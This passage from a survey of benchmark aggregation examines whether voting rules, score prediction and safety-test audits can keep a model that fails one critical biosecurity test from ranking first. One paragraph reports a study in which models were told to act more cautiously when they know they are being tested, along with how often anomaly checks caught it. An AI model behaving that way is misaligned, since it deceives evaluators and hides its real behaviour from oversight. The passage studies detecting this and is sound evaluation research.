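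Results on real data were better, mainly because most of the true uncovered sets had a single member. In one experiment, Alqithami kept 10 percent of the ballots from the 36 human preference datasets mentioned earlier. Simply counting the remaining ballots recovered the exact uncovered set about 80 percent of the time.

Another experiment used only cases in which the set included several competitors but not all of them. It covered three elections and nine sports competitions and kept 25 percent of the records. The best method recovered the exact set about 32 percent of the time, while Soft Tournament Equilibrium did so about 10 percent of the time.

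Deleting a ballot also differs from hiding one model's score because it removes every candidate's result at once, much like dropping a whole benchmark. A developer that withholds a bad biology score removes only its own model's result.

The previous section's score of 0.625 (5/8) for candidates with no data comes from filling every gap with even odds. A rival C covers A if C beats A and everything that A beats, and Alqithami's proof calculates how strongly C appears to cover A.

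1. For any third candidate, the method multiplies the probability that A beats it by the probability that C does not, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is the evidence that C fails to cover A.
2. The score for C covering A is then 1/2 × (1 − 1/4) = 3/8.
3. Every rival has the same score, so A's score for being uncovered is 1 − 3/8 = 5/8.

The result is 5/8 for any list of three or more candidates, so a cutoff of one half would accept all of them. The result also differs from the probability of belonging to the uncovered set. With three candidates, that probability is 1/2 if all eight possible tournaments are equally likely, because each candidate is in the set in four of them. The certificates in the previous section avoid this problem because they use only recorded results.

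### A model with one untested weakness

The methods that predict scores assume that a model's known results are a good guide to its missing ones. This is often reasonable for capability tests, but it fails for a model that does well on everything except one hazard that nobody has tested.

In an earlier example, D scored 99 percent on four tests and 40 percent on biological misuse, while R scored 86 percent on all five. If D's biology score were missing, a simple prediction from D's general strength and the test's difficulty would be 86 + 13 = 99 percent, because D is 13 points ahead of R on each of the other four tests. D's mean would rise from 87.2 to 99 percent, and D would appear to pass a test that it failed by 40 points.

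Item response theory and the Rosetta Stone method would make much the same mistake, because they would estimate a high ability from D's four high scores and so predict a high score on biology. BenchPress's second factor could help if other models with similar scores had also failed the biology test, but it cannot detect a weakness that only D has. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* acknowledges that the method cannot reliably predict scores for a model with no close match in the table.

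None of the experiments described here hid failed safety tests and checked whether a method would predict the failures. The nearest evidence concerns the only benchmark labelled as a safety test in the BenchPress table, the safety part of a collection called OLMES. For each of 132 benchmarks, the researchers found the other benchmark whose scores correlated with it most closely. The typical best match had a correlation of 0.97. The safety test's best match was HumanEval, a coding benchmark, with a correlation of 0.62, the lowest of the 132.

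A correlation of 0.62 means the coding scores account for only about 38 percent of the variation in the safety scores. The contrast with other benchmarks is probably somewhat exaggerated, since some of the highest correlations come from only five models. One safety benchmark also cannot show how well BenchPress would predict a test of biological misuse. But the result is a reason not to assume that BenchPress predicts safety scores as accurately as it usually predicts other scores.

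The usual measures of accuracy could also hide the problem. Suppose 84 models have taken the biology test and D comes last, but a method predicts that D comes first and gets the order of all the others right. Of the 3,486 pairs of models, only the 83 that include D are in the wrong order. The method would order 97.6 percent of pairs correctly even though it put the most dangerous model at the top.

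The median error would barely change either. The researchers chose medians because a few very large errors would dominate an average. A median is a sensible way to describe a typical prediction, but on a critical test a single large error can matter most.

Smaller errors can matter too. In the first section's table, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are within 3.3 points of one another on biological misuse, which is less than BenchPress's median error of 4.6. BenchPress's errors tend to be smaller on benchmarks where the models' scores are close together, so it might do better here. But a prediction would still be weak evidence about which of the three is safest.

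BenchPress can estimate how reliable each prediction is, based on how much related data the table contains and whether several prediction methods agree. The fifth of predictions rated most reliable had a median error of only 1.8 points. An evaluator could use these reliability estimates to decide which capability tests to skip.

It is a weaker safeguard for D, because several methods could agree on the same wrong answer if they all relied on D's other scores. A better use of these methods is to predict some of the coding and mathematics scores, so that the money saved can pay for the biology test.

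## Re-ranking recorded benchmark results

In theory any pattern of wins can arise, but real benchmark tables may rarely contain cycles or pairs of models that swap places when a third is added. Several groups have tested this by applying voting rules to published scores. Most of these scores measure capability or people's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous models.

### The case for voting rules

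Rofin and colleagues, like Lanctot and colleagues, want to replace averages with voting rules, partly because of the problems with scales and outliers described earlier. Both groups also point out that theorists have worked out which properties each rule has, so an evaluator can decide which properties matter and choose a rule that has them.

Lanctot and colleagues check nine rules for three properties: Condorcet consistency, clone consistency and population consistency. Clone consistency means that adding near-copies of a model doesn't change the result. Population consistency means that if two separate groups of tests produce the same winner, the combined tests must produce it too. The Borda count has only population consistency, ranked pairs has the other two, and only the maximal lottery has all three. None of these properties prevents a dangerous model like D, which came first on four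 tests and failed biology, from winning.

Rofin and colleagues re-ranked the systems on GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose leaderboards included a score for humans. On GLUE, humans ranked 15th by mean score but second under plurality, which counts the tasks on which each system came first. On SuperGLUE, a machine had the highest mean score, but humans came first under plurality and Copeland's rule, and there was no Condorcet winner. Whether machines had overtaken people on these tasks depended partly on how the scores were combined.

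The ranking also depends on the task weights. Of the 22 entries on SuperGLUE, ten could win or tie every head-to-head comparison under some choice of weights. Google's T5, for example, did so when two tasks had half the weight each and the rest had none. A developer that can choose the weights after seeing the scores therefore has a good chance of finding some that put its model first.

A third collection, VALUE, tests systems on video. Humans had scores on only six of its 11 tasks, but they were the Condorcet winner on the tasks they shared with each system. Six is a bare majority of 11, so humans are certain to beat a system, whatever the missing scores turn out to be, only if they beat it on all six.

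Lanctot and colleagues found that the rules mostly agreed. All nine ranked the same program first among eight that played 54 Atari games. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among 25 models and came first under every rule. It had the top score on every task except web shopping. This is the same pattern as D's, except that the task GPT-4 didn't lead was harmless rather than critical.

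An older method, Nash averaging, would have detected the exception. It uses the task weights that an imagined opponent would choose to make the best available score as low as possible. On AgentBench, the opponent put 86.5 percent of the weight on web shopping and none on six of the eight tasks. Lanctot and colleagues consider this a fault because it discards most of the data.

Putting more weight on the leader's weak spot doesn't always keep a dangerous model out of first place. Suppose again that D scores 0.99 on four tests and 0.40 on biology, while its safer rival R scores 0.86 on all five. The opponent can't push the best score below 0.86, because R averages 0.86 under any weights, but it can reach 0.86 by giving biology at least 22 percent of the weight. Nash averaging uses the most even weights that achieve this, so biology gets 22 percent. D's weighted mean is then also 0.86, and the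 two models tie for first.

### How often cycles and reversals occur

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in results from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The results come from HELM, an evaluation project that also recorded how long each model took and how much text it produced. The voters here are different measures of performance on the same questions. On formal logic, three of these measures produce a cycle:

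| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, or 89 percent. For each subject, they searched for cycles using every set of three measures out of six and every trio of models, which gives up to 30,800 combinations with 22 models. A subject counted if even one combination produced a cycle, so the 89 percent doesn't measure how often comparisons produce cycles.

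They also checked whether adding a model could reverse the order of two others. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added another model. In 44 subjects, at least one of the 105 pairs of original models changed order. In world history, for example, adding a version of Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was the least accurate of the 16, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered Claude's rank for time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged.

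The same paper has better evidence on how common cycles are. Gordienko and colleagues took 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures, and checked every subject for each combination. The majority results formed a consistent ranking in 93.7 percent of these 198,702 cases, compared with 66.6 percent for random rankings. The share falls as the list of models grows:

| Models, compared on three measures | Consistent ranking, HELM results | Consistent ranking, random |
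|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 14.2% |

Cycles would probably be more common with more varied tests than these figures suggest. Four of the six measures scored the same answers in slightly different ways, and any three of those four always gave a consistent ranking. Combining one accuracy measure with time and length gave a consistent ranking 80.8 percent of the time.

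Single-peaked rankings, which rule out cycles when the number of voters is odd, were also much more common when only accuracy was measured. Rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures. This included 411 of the 415 combinations that used only accuracy measures, but only a third of those that included time or length. The one-third figure is the better guide because a critical test may also rank models quite differently from capability tests.

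A cycle lower down the list doesn't affect which model comes first. When the voters were accuracy, time and length, there was a Condorcet winner, a model that beat all the others, in 3,965 of 4,731 cases (84 percent). Gordienko and colleagues also found a Condorcet winner among simpler machine-learning programs on 60 of 63 datasets in the PMLB collection and 61 of 80 in OpenML. The preference data described earlier usually had one too.

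Reversals seem to be more common than cycles at the top. Rofin and colleagues started with two random entries from SuperGLUE, added the other 20 one by one, and counted how often the first two changed order. Over 50 runs, the average was 5.4 times under the Borda count, 0.9 under Copeland's rule and zero under the mean score. Because they added the entries at random, these averages are closer to a base rate than the 44 subjects out of 57. The choice of other models on the list is therefore a concern when Borda points decide between a dangerous model and a safe one.

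### Varied tests give less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt asked whether a benchmark can include varied tests and still produce a stable ranking. They measure how much the tests disagree by adding up each model's ranks across n tests. If there are m models, and Σ is the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their average, the diversity score is

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)).

If every test gives the same order, W is 0. In the three-test cycle from the first section, each model's ranks add up to 6, so Σ is 0 and W is 1.

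The stability measure depends on how the benchmark combines its tests. For benchmarks that use the mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for those whose addition would change the order at the top the most. Adding models can't change how the existing ones rank by average score, so for benchmarks that use the mean they replaced some of the correct answers on each test with random ones. This leaves the expected order on each test unchanged but shrinks the gaps between models.

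| Benchmark | Diversity (W) | Pairs reversed, worst case | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

The more the tests disagreed, the less stable the ranking was. The correlation between this disagreement and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks that use the mean and 0.61 for those that use the mean win rate. In over half of the 11 win-rate benchmarks, at least one top model could move half the maximum distance or more.

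These are worst cases found by searching, like the cycles in 51 subjects. Zhang and Hardt's searches could randomise almost all the answers on a test. When at least half the answers had to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM fell from 54 to 13 percent. It's debatable whether this kind of noise is an "irrelevant" change, as they call it, because shrinking the gaps between models' scores on a test has the same effect on the average as giving the test less weight. Few people would call it irrelevant to give the biology test almost no weight.

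The most stable benchmark is a single test copied many times, but it would not measure any other ability or hazard. A critical test is most useful when it ranks models differently from the rest, so including one brings some instability. D can also win without an especially varied set of tests. With D, R and one middling model, the five-test example has a diversity score of 0.48.

### How many tests a developer would have to rig

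A developer can also inflate a model's scores by training it on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each model on two leaderboards, how many tests a developer would have to train it on to reach first place. The paper assumes that training on a test gives a perfect score there and leaves the model's other scores unchanged. The table shows the median number of tests.

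| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the best plan is to start with the tests where the model has the most room to improve. If it trails the leader by an average of ten points on 24 tasks, it has to gain 240 points in total to catch up, which it could do by gaining 60 points on each of four tasks.

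Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half of the tests can't lose to any other model, however badly it does on the other half, and this study counts a tie as good enough. So no model needs rigged results on more than 12 of 24 tasks or 29 of 57 subjects, and the typical model needs exactly that many.

The mean win rate is harder to rig because a model's low rankings on the remaining tests still count. A weak model on BIG-Bench Hard could rank below thousands of others on each remaining task.

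Strong models need training on fewer subjects to rank first. With training on five or fewer MMLU subjects, three of the 22 models would each rank first under the arithmetic mean. Under pairwise majority or the mean win rate, only the model that already ranked first would do so.

The calculation assumes favorable conditions for cheating, but leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. Still, computational difficulty gives little protection against rigging. Finding the smallest set of tests to rig under the Borda count is NP-hard in general, but standard software solved the equivalent mean-win-rate problem for every model on both leaderboards.

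Depending on the rule, rigging can either hide a dangerous score or outweigh it with higher scores on other tests. Suppose D scores 80 percent on four tests and 40 percent on biology, while R scores 86 percent on all five. To match R's mean, D needs 70 more points in total. It can gain up to 60 on biology and 20 on each other test, so the quickest way to overtake R is to train on biology and one other test. With perfect scores on both, D comes first, but its biology score doesn't reflect its real behaviour.

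Under pairwise majority, D beats R 3–2 if it is trained on three of the tests other than biology, even though its biology failure remains in the recorded results.

The rule that is hardest to rig also has the reversal problem. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, but its 2025 capabilities leaderboard switched to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are ranked.

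### Rankings based on people's votes

Some leaderboards use human judgments instead of scored tests. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength θᵢ. The probability that i beats j is σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which item response theory also uses to turn a number into a probability. LMArena chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Elo chess ratings use the same function on a different scale.

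Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength score, so it can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time, all three get the same score and tie in the ranking.

Bradley–Terry also shares a weakness with the Borda count. At the best fit, the number of wins the formula expects for each model equals the number it actually has. If every pair meets equally often, the order by strength is therefore the order by total wins. Suppose each pair gets 100 votes, and W is a weak third model:

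| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| R against D | 60–40 |
| R against W | 75–25 |
| D against W | 90–10 |

R has 135 wins and D has 130, so R ranks first. If someone submits an identical copy of W, R's total rises to 210 and D's to 220, so D ranks first even though R still beats every other model head to head.

A company can easily submit near-identical models, such as an old version or a slightly altered one. Submitting copies of D wouldn't help D here, because R would win 60 of every 100 votes against each copy, while D would win only 50. A developer gains by submitting copies of a weak model that its main product beats unusually often.

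Adding copies of a model can distort the predictions even when the ranking stays the same. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. The fitted chance of A beating C is about 78 percent with one B but drops to 63 percent with ten copies of B, because the many close contests outweigh the lopsided one.

A handful of votes can also decide first place. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) estimated how much each vote affects the models' estimated strengths, deleted or reversed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking. Among 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, deleting five or reversing three was enough to replace the leader. Other leaderboards were more stable. On MT-Bench, with 3,355 votes, replacing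 the leader took 92 deletions or 46 reversals.

These are again the most damaging changes available. Altering up to 30 votes at random barely affected the order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than the margin of error, and this took about 13 times as many changes on average. A lead that depends on three votes is best treated as a tie.

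### Choosing models by lottery

A maximal lottery handles both cycles and copies by assigning each model a probability instead of a rank. The margin of i over j is i's wins against j minus its losses to j, divided by the number of votes comparing the two. A lottery is maximal if a model drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero against every rival. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1. In a cycle of three models with equal margins, each gets one-third.

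In the example with the weak model W, maximal lotteries give R all the probability however many copies of W there are. If someone copies R, the copies share its probability. This is why Lanctot and colleagues prefer the method to the other eight rules. They turn its results into a ranking by removing the winners and repeating the procedure. On AgentBench, each of the first six rounds had a single winner.

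Missing comparisons are a serious problem for this method. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, set the margin between two models to zero if nobody has compared them. A model with no comparisons then has a zero margin against every rival, so choosing it with certainty is a maximal lottery. The same is true of any model with no recorded losing margin. As with possible winners, a developer can keep its model in contention by avoiding comparisons the model would lose.

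Khalaf and colleagues mainly worry that a lottery based on everyone's votes can serve some groups badly. They divided LMArena votes by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two language groups drawn at random disagreed about the winner 42 to 47 percent of the time. The ordinary maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. Their alternative, a robust lottery that maximises the lowest win rate in any group, divided the probability among four models. It improved results for the worst-served groups and made them slightly worse for the best-served ones.

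An evaluator could protect a critical test by putting it in its own group. Suppose D beats R on four tests and loses to it on biology. The ordinary maximal lottery always chooses D. If biology is one group and the other four tests are another, a fully robust lottery gives D and R a probability of one-half each, because any other split does worse in one of the groups. The dangerous model, D, is then chosen half the time instead of always, which is still unacceptable.

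*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, addresses the same disagreement between users by asking instead whether the top few models include something for every large group. A set of k top models is locally stable if there is no model outside it that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model in it.

Suppose 60 percent of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40 percent rank them in exactly the reverse order. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top. But 40 percent of users, more than one-third, prefer f to all three, so this top three is not locally stable. Replacing c with f makes it stable. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population with the same head-to-head results in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. Bradley–Terry ranks the models the same way for both populations because it doesn't use information about which votes came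 from the same person.

The paper's method needs a number of comparisons from each user roughly proportional to k. The proof guarantees only that the share of users who prefer some outside model is at most about 16/k, which is more than 100% for a top ten and so rules nothing out. In experiments based on LMArena data, the method did much better than this bound, while the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes violated local stability.

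Local stability protects minorities, even one that prefers a dangerous model. If f were the model most willing to help with weapons and 40 percent of users liked it best, the rule would still require f to be in the top three. When tests are the voters, a single critical test among five is 20 percent of the electorate. It could force the model it ranks first into the top group only when k is at least six, and it couldn't remove D from the group at any value of k.

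### How little of this concerns safety

None of these studies applied a tournament solution to a set of safety tests. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard test knowledge and reasoning, AgentBench tests practical tasks, and LMArena records which answer a visitor liked. A vote on LMArena can favor the less safe model, since someone who asks for dangerous instructions may prefer the model that supplies them.

Zhang and Hardt's collection is slightly more relevant because it includes HELM's fairness tests and a benchmark that checks image generators for nudity. However, they ranked the models by mean win rate and measured only diversity and stability.

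Rofin and colleagues combined safety-related tests with others in one ranking. They compared seven small language models on language tasks, use of computing resources and three tests of social bias. DeBERTa was best at the language tasks but mediocre on bias. The plain Borda count favoured compact models that used few computing resources, because there were four measures of resource use for every language task and each measure counted as a full vote.

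They then gave 40 percent of the weight to performance and 30 percent each to cost and bias. DistilBERT came first when they added up the weighted points. When they used the same scores and weights but ranked the models within each category before combining the three rankings, the winner was ALBERT, which also had the best results on bias. None of the bias tests had a pass mark, so the results can't show whether either winner was good enough to use.

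## Do safety tests measure safety?

A voting rule treats each test's ranking as evidence about which model is better. If a safety test's ranking mostly reflects chance, the scoring method or general ability, it is poor evidence of how dangerous a model is. Several audits from 2026 examined how much common safety tests depend on these factors.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a collection of five benchmarks that Kaiyom and colleagues introduced in 2024. They tested whether its scores measure a single attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, using the published results of 81 models on the four datasets that could plausibly measure it. A model passed an item only if two AI judges both gave its response a perfect score.

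Three of the four datasets are saturated, meaning that almost every model passes almost every item. Their average pass rates were between 92 and 94 percent. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67 percent, separated the models well enough to analyse.

When models are this close together, chance often decides which one ranks higher. Suppose R's true refusal rate on harmful requests is 93.5 percent and D's is 92.5 percent. On a test of 100 independent prompts, R would score higher about 55 percent of the time and D about 34 percent, and they would tie the rest of the time. Pairwise majority counts a higher score on this test as a full vote, even though it is only weak evidence of which model refuses more harmful requests.

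Several saturated tests can outvote a good one. Suppose R leads D by 20 points on HarmBench, and they are equally good on three saturated datasets. If chance decides the winner on each of those three, D wins them all one time in eight and beats R 3–1. Three times in eight, D wins two of them and ties with R overall. R therefore wins only half the time, despite a large lead on the one test that separates them. The mean score is less affected, because a few random points on the saturated tests rarely cancel a 20-point lead.

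A saturated test can still be a good critical test. If 80 models pass and one fails badly, the test has served its purpose, even though it cannot rank the other 80. Stewart and colleagues also note that a saturated dataset may still measure weaker models well.

### Several behaviours in one score

HarmBench has a different problem. The audit used 398 of its items: 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues used item response theory to compare whether the results are better explained by a single ability across all items or by a separate ability for each of the three kinds.

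They hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. They measured error with log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to what happened. The best one-ability version had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the three-ability version. Copyright stood out the most, perhaps because reproducing a text depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training. But even without the copyright items, two abilities predicted the responses better than one.

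A single HarmBench score can therefore hide a serious failure. Suppose D fails all 56 items on chemical and biological harm but passes everything else, while R reproduces copyrighted text on 60 items and passes everything else. D passes 342 items and R passes 338, so HarmBench counts as a vote for D. The score is compensatory, meaning that passes on some items offset failures on others, even before a voting rule combines HarmBench with other tests.

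The finding applies to these 81 models and to HELM's way of scoring HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with the benchmark's original scoring program.

### The same answers under different scorers

A safety benchmark has two parts, a set of prompts and a method for scoring the answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two by using each of five benchmarks' scoring methods on answers to the prompts from all five. They tested 13 open models and generated each answer only once, so every method scored the same answers and any difference between their results came from the scoring.

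The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scoring method | Share of answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

ForbiddenQuestions uses an older AI judge that treats almost anything resembling an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, changing the scorer usually moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, although they call this evidence suggestive because they had only 13 models.

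A scorer that is equally harsh on every model keeps them in the same order, but it can still affect which ones meet a minimum standard, and so which ones count as dangerous. If the pass mark were 80 percent safe answers, the average model in this study would fail under the first scorer, with 2.6 percent, and pass under the last, with about 88 percent.

The order of the models changed too, mostly in the middle. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of this analysis because it hardly distinguished between the models. Under the other four scorers, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. But the rank of one model adapted for finance varied over nine positions, and the ranks of two other specialised models each varied over six. A single benchmark is therefore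 more dependable for identifying the safest or least safe models than for choosing between two in the middle.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. The study did not examine biological weapons or cyberattacks in particular, so it does not show how well scorers agree on the most critical tests.

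Weak judges can miss the worst failures. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges of several sizes on conversations in Norwegian. Of the conversations that a leading model rated as high or critical risk, the smallest judge rated 44 percent as low risk or a pass. Two larger judges that could run locally did so for about 10 percent.

The formula that turns judgements into a score can also mislead. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main measure is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct and R is the share of unsafe records that it labels "unsafe". Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has P = 0.527 and R = 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues,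 2026) reports that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

### Tests with the same label often disagree

If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then excluded four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems.

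Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently produced similar rankings of models, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than testing the same concept did. The formats were multiple-choice questions, written answers that must match a set answer, and written answers graded by an AI judge. In a regression that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. A model could therefore win several safety votes because it does well in one format.

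Some safety tests seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias, might tell a model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were more similar to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to their rankings on the other bias tests.

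Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that bias and refusal may each cover several distinct behaviours, which would give an evaluator good reason to include several tests. But an evaluator can't tell what a test adds from its label alone.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for the underlying behaviours that safety benchmarks measure, whatever the benchmarks are called. They ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and used the 134 models with complete scores to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. Three factors explained 77 percent of the variation between models, while a single factor explained only 47 percent.

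| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

The benchmarks group by scoring method rather than by label, so the factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. Five of the eight are labelled as tests of refusing harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the factors only summarise the pattern, and that the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

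They also tested whether unusual answers could expose a model that is more cautious when it knows it is being tested. They instructed models to behave this way on HarmBench, sometimes on every prompt and sometimes only on certain ones. A check for improbable combinations of passes and failures caught at least 90 percent of the cases limited to certain prompts, but only 35 percent of those covering every prompt. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised detection to between 94 and 97 percent. The methods might do worse against a model trained to evade them.

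### Five votes for refusal

In the same study, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked models almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. Using both therefore adds little information but gives two votes to the behaviour they both measure.

Suppose a suite has five tests of ordinary refusal and one critical test of biological misuse. Model D is stricter than model R on ordinary requests but fails the biology test. If each test counts as one vote, D beats R 5–1, although the five votes may amount to one piece of evidence counted five times. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average has the same fault.

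The grouping method of Rofin and colleagues would have the five refusal tests share one vote, making the result 1–1. But someone has to decide which tests belong together, and tests can be partly alike. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) propose using the distance between tests instead of fixed groups. Similar tests share some of their weight, and every test keeps at least a little. Adding a near-copy of a test should affect only the weights of tests close to it.

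Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works with any distance measure. Their main example is repeated posts in a news feed, but they also mention benchmarks. One version of the method has three steps:

1. Choose a cutoff distance and link every pair of tests that are no further apart than that.
2. Put tests with exactly the same links in one class, counting each test as linked to itself. Give every class the same total weight and divide it equally among the members.
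3. Repeat this for every cutoff from zero up to a chosen maximum, and average the weights.

Suppose the five refusal tests are 0.1 from one another, the biology test is 0.6 from all of them, and the maximum cutoff is 0.5. For cutoffs below 0.1, which make up a fifth of the range, no tests are linked and biology gets one-sixth of the weight. For the other four-fifths, the refusal tests form one class and biology gets half. Biology's average weight is 1/5 × 1/6 + 4/5 × 1/2, or about 43 percent. With 20 more refusal tests of the same kind, biology would still get about 41 percent, whereas equal weighting would give it less than 4 percent.

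This largely corrects the redundancy, but D still beats R by 57 percent to 43. If the suite also included a coding test that D won, D's lead would grow. Clone-robust weighting stops an evaluator from winning by repeating tests, but it doesn't let a critical test decide the result. Berriaud and colleagues say that their conditions don't account for quality or relevance, so a trivial test can get as much weight as a vital one if both are equally different from the rest.

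The evaluator also has to choose how to measure the distance between tests. One option is to call two tests close if they rank models similarly. But if most models that refuse ordinary requests also refuse biological ones, the biology test would look like another refusal test and get less weight. The biology test is meant to catch models like D, which refuses ordinary requests but not biological ones.

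### Balance of Benchmarks

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) measures the distance between tests by comparing their written descriptions. It covers 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, with only 10.3 percent of the possible scores available. Its method, like the Rosetta Stone method of Ho and colleagues, fits a curve to each benchmark so that easy and hard ones share a single scale of ability.

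It then gives benchmark i a weight proportional to 1/ρᵢ, where

ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2h²).

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the descriptions of benchmarks i and j, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A benchmark unlike any other has a ρ of about 1, because the sum includes the benchmark itself, at distance zero. If five benchmarks have identical descriptions and no other close neighbours, each has a ρ of about 5 and gets about one-fifth the weight of a benchmark unlike any other.

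To test how duplicate benchmarks affect rankings, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of each of eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting and 0.63 places under Lin and Lin's method. When they reworded the copies' descriptions, the average under their method was still below one place.

Missing scores can reverse the benefit of the new weights. When each copy had scores for only a quarter of the models that had taken the original, models moved an average of 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal ones. This is because a group of five copies gets only one-fifth of its intended weight for a model that has a score on just one of them.

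A developer could exploit this by withholding results. Suppose D failed five nearly identical biology tests and its developer reports only one of the results. That failure would count for a fifth of what it should. Lin and Lin fix the problem by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it reports, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places. D's one reported failure would then get the group's full weight. However, no choice of weights could account for the failures if the developer withheld all five results.

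The method also did not clearly predict held-out benchmark rankings better than equal weighting did. It works at a finer scale than broad topics, so five refusal tests with clearly different descriptions could still keep most of their five votes.

### When a high score is a hazard

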